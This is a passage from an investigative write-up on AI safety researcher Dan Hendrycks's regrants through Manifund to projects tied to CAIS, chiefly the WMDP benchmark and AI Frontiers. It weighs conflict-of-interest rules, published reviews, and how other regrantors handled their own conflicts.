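Hendrycks could have made only a few other grants in 2023. According to Manifund, the five large regrantors supported 15 grants in total that year. Hubinger made nine. Another three were Aschenbrenner's grant for computing costs, Gleave's grant for introductory material on a mathematical theory of learning, and the WMDP grant. That leaves about three from Hendrycks, Gleave and Hume combined, or four if Manifund counted the WMDP grant in 2024.

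No similar count exists for 2024. In its 2026 post about possible regrantors, Manifund credits Hendrycks with only the two grants in the table, but this is weak evidence that he made no others. In the same post, Manifund names only three projects for Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who runs the training programme MATS, although Kidd has made more than 70 donations through the site.

Any grant to an unrelated project would lower the CAIS-linked share, though probably not below half. If Hendrycks had directed $400,000 in each of the two years, and all the money beyond the known grants had gone to projects with no tie to him, the share would have been 55%.

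### The money CAIS raised for itself

CAIS also raised money on Manifund as an ordinary applicant. Its fundraiser, "Research Staff for AI Safety Research Projects", had raised $26,710 as of May 2024. This money is separate from Hendrycks's budget, and nothing shows he directed any of it, so it is not in the table.

CAIS wrote that it had only 3.5 full-time researchers, several interns and more projects than it could staff. It wanted to hire research engineers and pay for data and computing. Donors could say which projects they wanted to support, including a virology benchmark and a set of intelligence tests meant to work even on systems far more intelligent than people. In a later progress report on Manifund, CAIS listed three new papers, including one on safeguards that are hard to remove from a model, and said its next steps were the virology benchmark and the intelligence tests.

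It isn't clear who gave the $26,710. In a comment that appears to be about this fundraiser, Kidd wrote that he would "likely regrant" to it because he thought CAIS was great, but that he first wanted to look for projects less likely to get funding from Open Philanthropy or other large funders. Kidd's profile lists no donations to CAIS.

### Manifund's rules

Manifund has published at least two versions of its rule on regrantors who fund their own projects.

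| Subject | Earlier wording, probably 2023 | Wording in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A regrantor's own projects | Allowed | Allowed "in certain circumstances", including projects the regrantor advises |
| Checks on these grants | More scrutiny before the money goes out | A more rigorous bar before the money goes out |
| The regrantor's own salary | No mention | Generally not allowed |
| Manifund's veto | For any reason, with strong deference to regrantors | For any reason, with frequent deference to regrantors |

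The earlier wording is undated but probably from 2023, because one copy of the page on Manifund opens with nearly the same description of regranting as the July 2023 launch announcement. The later wording was on Manifund's site by March 2025. That page also quotes Aschenbrenner on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark released in November 2024, so this version can't be older than that, although Manifund may have written the rule itself sooner.

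The earlier version therefore almost certainly applied to the WMDP grant, and either could have applied to AISS.

Both versions would allow the WMDP grant. Hendrycks disclosed his advisory role, and nothing in the application suggests that any of the money would go to him.

AISS is harder to judge. Hendrycks's disclosure, "I will be advising this project", was almost identical, but the Manifund application also listed him on the team and asked for staff salaries. He had not concealed this, since anyone who read the whole page could see it. But readers would look for it in the conflict-of-interest note, which on its own made him sound like an outside adviser.

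Manifund's later rule restricted what regrantors could pay themselves, but its wording doesn't cover their colleagues, so the salaries don't show that the grant broke it. The application didn't say that Hendrycks would fill any of the paid jobs. He became editor-in-chief, but there is no evidence that the grant paid him for it. The budget he reviewed would probably settle the question, but it isn't public. Manifund also didn't specify which "circumstances" would justify funding a regrantor's own project, so it is hard to say whether AISS qualified.

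### How closely did Manifund look?

Rachel Weinberg's comment on the WMDP application is the only visible record of a staff decision on either grant. She cut the grant because the pool was depleted, and she didn't mention that Hendrycks was advising the project. The AISS page has a comment from Hendrycks but none from Manifund's staff.

Staff may still have made the extra check. Under both versions of the rule, Manifund makes the check before it pays out, and it could do this by email or in conversation, leaving nothing on the project page. Manifund had to approve both grants, so somebody presumably looked at them. The public can see only the regrantor's disclosure and that the money went out. A sentence or two from staff on why they accepted the conflict would have made the promise of closer scrutiny much easier to believe.

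The most detailed public scrutiny of AISS came about four months after the grant, in Richardson's review. He put AISS among three grants that may not have been a good fit for regranting, mainly because the regrantor was also leading the project. Manifund deserves credit for publishing this about one of its best-known regrantors, but by then the review could only affect later grants.

### The case for funding a project close to home

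The point of regranting was to use local knowledge, and Hendrycks knew more about what CAIS could do than any outside funder would have learned from an application. Manifund also wrote in its launch announcement that regrantors could start projects by approaching people, launching prizes or founding organisations. Starting a new publication staffed by the regrantor's colleagues is close to founding an organisation.

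The donor may not have minded the links to CAIS either. Donor D nominated Hendrycks in 2023, and someone who picks the director of CAIS to give away money can expect some of it to go to work CAIS cares about. This argument is weaker for AISS, because the donor behind the 2024 budget is unknown.

Public write-ups also offer some protection, since other regrantors and donors could challenge Hendrycks's reasons on the site. Many private foundations publish less about each grant. But this protection depends on somebody reading the page and objecting, and nobody seems to have objected on the AISS page.

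### The case against

Richardson objected that the grant made little use of the regranting programme. Donors might defer to Hendrycks because they value his own work at CAIS, but then they could give to CAIS directly. Or they might value his ability to find and judge other people's work, which is what regranting is for. Richardson thought the AISS grant fit the first reason. He called it a reasonable use of money, but said he would be less optimistic about continuing the programme if regrantors mainly used it this way.

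Giving directly could also have been cheaper. By March 2025, Manifund was asking large donors to cover a 5% fee. If the same fee applied to the 2024 round, a donor would have paid another $12,500 on a $250,000 grant that CAIS's own director was always likely to make.

Hendrycks disputed the inclusion of AISS in Richardson's list. According to an editor's note in the review, he pointed out that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and said WMDP would be a better example because it was similar and had had more time to produce results. His objection about the timing was reasonable, and WMDP is good evidence that a regrantor can fund a project he is involved in and get something useful for the money.

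But this doesn't address Richardson's main point, which was about the route the money took. A donor who wanted more projects like WMDP could also have funded them by giving to CAIS. Richardson was somewhat open to Hendrycks's argument. He wrote that if AI Frontiers had a big positive impact, he might decide that getting it funded mattered more than how the money reached it.

Austin Chen also listed warning signs he saw in the three grants: they were for $100,000 or more, they went to established organisations that already had lots of money, and each came from a single, extremely busy regrantor. AISS matches all of these. WMDP matches most of them, but it went to two students backed by CAIS, not to an established organisation. Chen didn't think a match was necessarily bad. He noted that most regrants have only one regrantor behind them, and that a regrantor is sometimes right to put a whole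 budget into one grant.

### The 2025 guidance

When Manifund announced its regrantors for 2025, it gave guidance based on similar ideas. It wrote that good regrants are often local, small and fast. A local grant comes through the regrantor's own network, before large funders know about the opportunity. "Small" refers mainly to the organisation. One that has raised $1 million or more probably has a track record and a fundraising team, so large funders should already have noticed it. Speed matters most for urgent costs such as computing or travel. Manifund thought bigger funders were better suited to funding an organisation's yearly plans.

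Hendrycks made both grants before this guidance came out, so he can't have ignored it, but it is still useful for comparing them. WMDP was local, and it was urgent if the researchers wanted to influence NIST's standards. Pan and Li were also people a large foundation might have missed. AISS was local only because Hendrycks was funding his own team, and its plan to hire writers and editors looks more like the yearly budgeting that Manifund wanted to leave to others. Both grants were far above the $5,000 to $50,000 that Manifund suggested for early-stage projects.

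CAIS had almost certainly raised more than $1 million by then. Chen counted it among organisations with lots of money, and Kidd assumed several large funders might support it. But neither gave a figure for its income, so this comparison leaves out the size of the gap.

Manifund has not always mentioned the link to CAIS when promoting its grants. In its appeal for 2026, Manifund accurately describes WMDP as a research project by a PhD student and an undergraduate, but does not mention that Hendrycks advised them or that CAIS helped develop the benchmark. A donor who read only the appeal could easily see the grant as a discovery of two unknown students, which is only partly true.

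### What other regrantors did

Other regrantors had conflicts too, and they handled them in different ways.

Hubinger gave money to MATS, where he had mentored researchers. Manifund cited this in its 2025 guidance as an example of a less exciting grant, because the people he mentored had less funding and were less visible than MATS. His tie to MATS was weaker than Hendrycks's tie to AISS, since he didn't run MATS. His grant was also smaller. MATS raised $190,000 on Manifund in 2023, $150,000 of it from Hume, so Hubinger gave at most $40,000 that year.

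Joel Becker found a project on detecting and killing airborne germs but had a conflict of interest with the recipient, so he recommended it to another regrantor, Gavriel Kleinwaks, who judged it for herself and gave $41,700. This is probably the cleanest solution, because someone without the conflict makes the decision and the project still benefits from the knowledge of the regrantor who found it. It would have been harder with AISS, since few regrantors had $250,000 to spend.

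Kidd sometimes pays for only part of a project. When he supported a study of the impact of AI safety organisations, a subject in which he had an obvious stake, he left room for other donors to "mitigate my conflict of interest". He also asked the researcher to publish the key results so that others could spot discrepancies. But he paid the full $14,901 cost of an Australian training course while advising the organisation behind it. He relied on disclosure instead, explaining that the role was unpaid and listing his other connections to the Australian AI safety community.

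Kidd and Hendrycks differed most clearly in how they spent their money. Manifund credited Kidd with $250,000 in 2024, exactly the amount that Hendrycks gave to AISS. This may mean that $250,000 was also Hendrycks's full budget for the year, although one other regrantor's deposit is weak evidence. Kidd spread nearly all of his money over about 30 donations, the largest of which was $39,000 for an AI safety textbook, and MATS is not among the projects named on his list. His approach takes far more time, and many of his grants were for things like travel costs that could never have produced a benchmark or a publication. But it makes it much easier to see how well he judges other people's projects than it is with Hendrycks, for whom there are only two grants to examine, both of which he was involved in.

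Hendrycks was not among Manifund's first ten regrantors for 2025, and Manifund gave no reason. In 2026 it named him among the past regrantors it would be excited to have back, though the list included people who had not yet agreed. Each person on the list would start with $50,000, a fifth of what AISS received.
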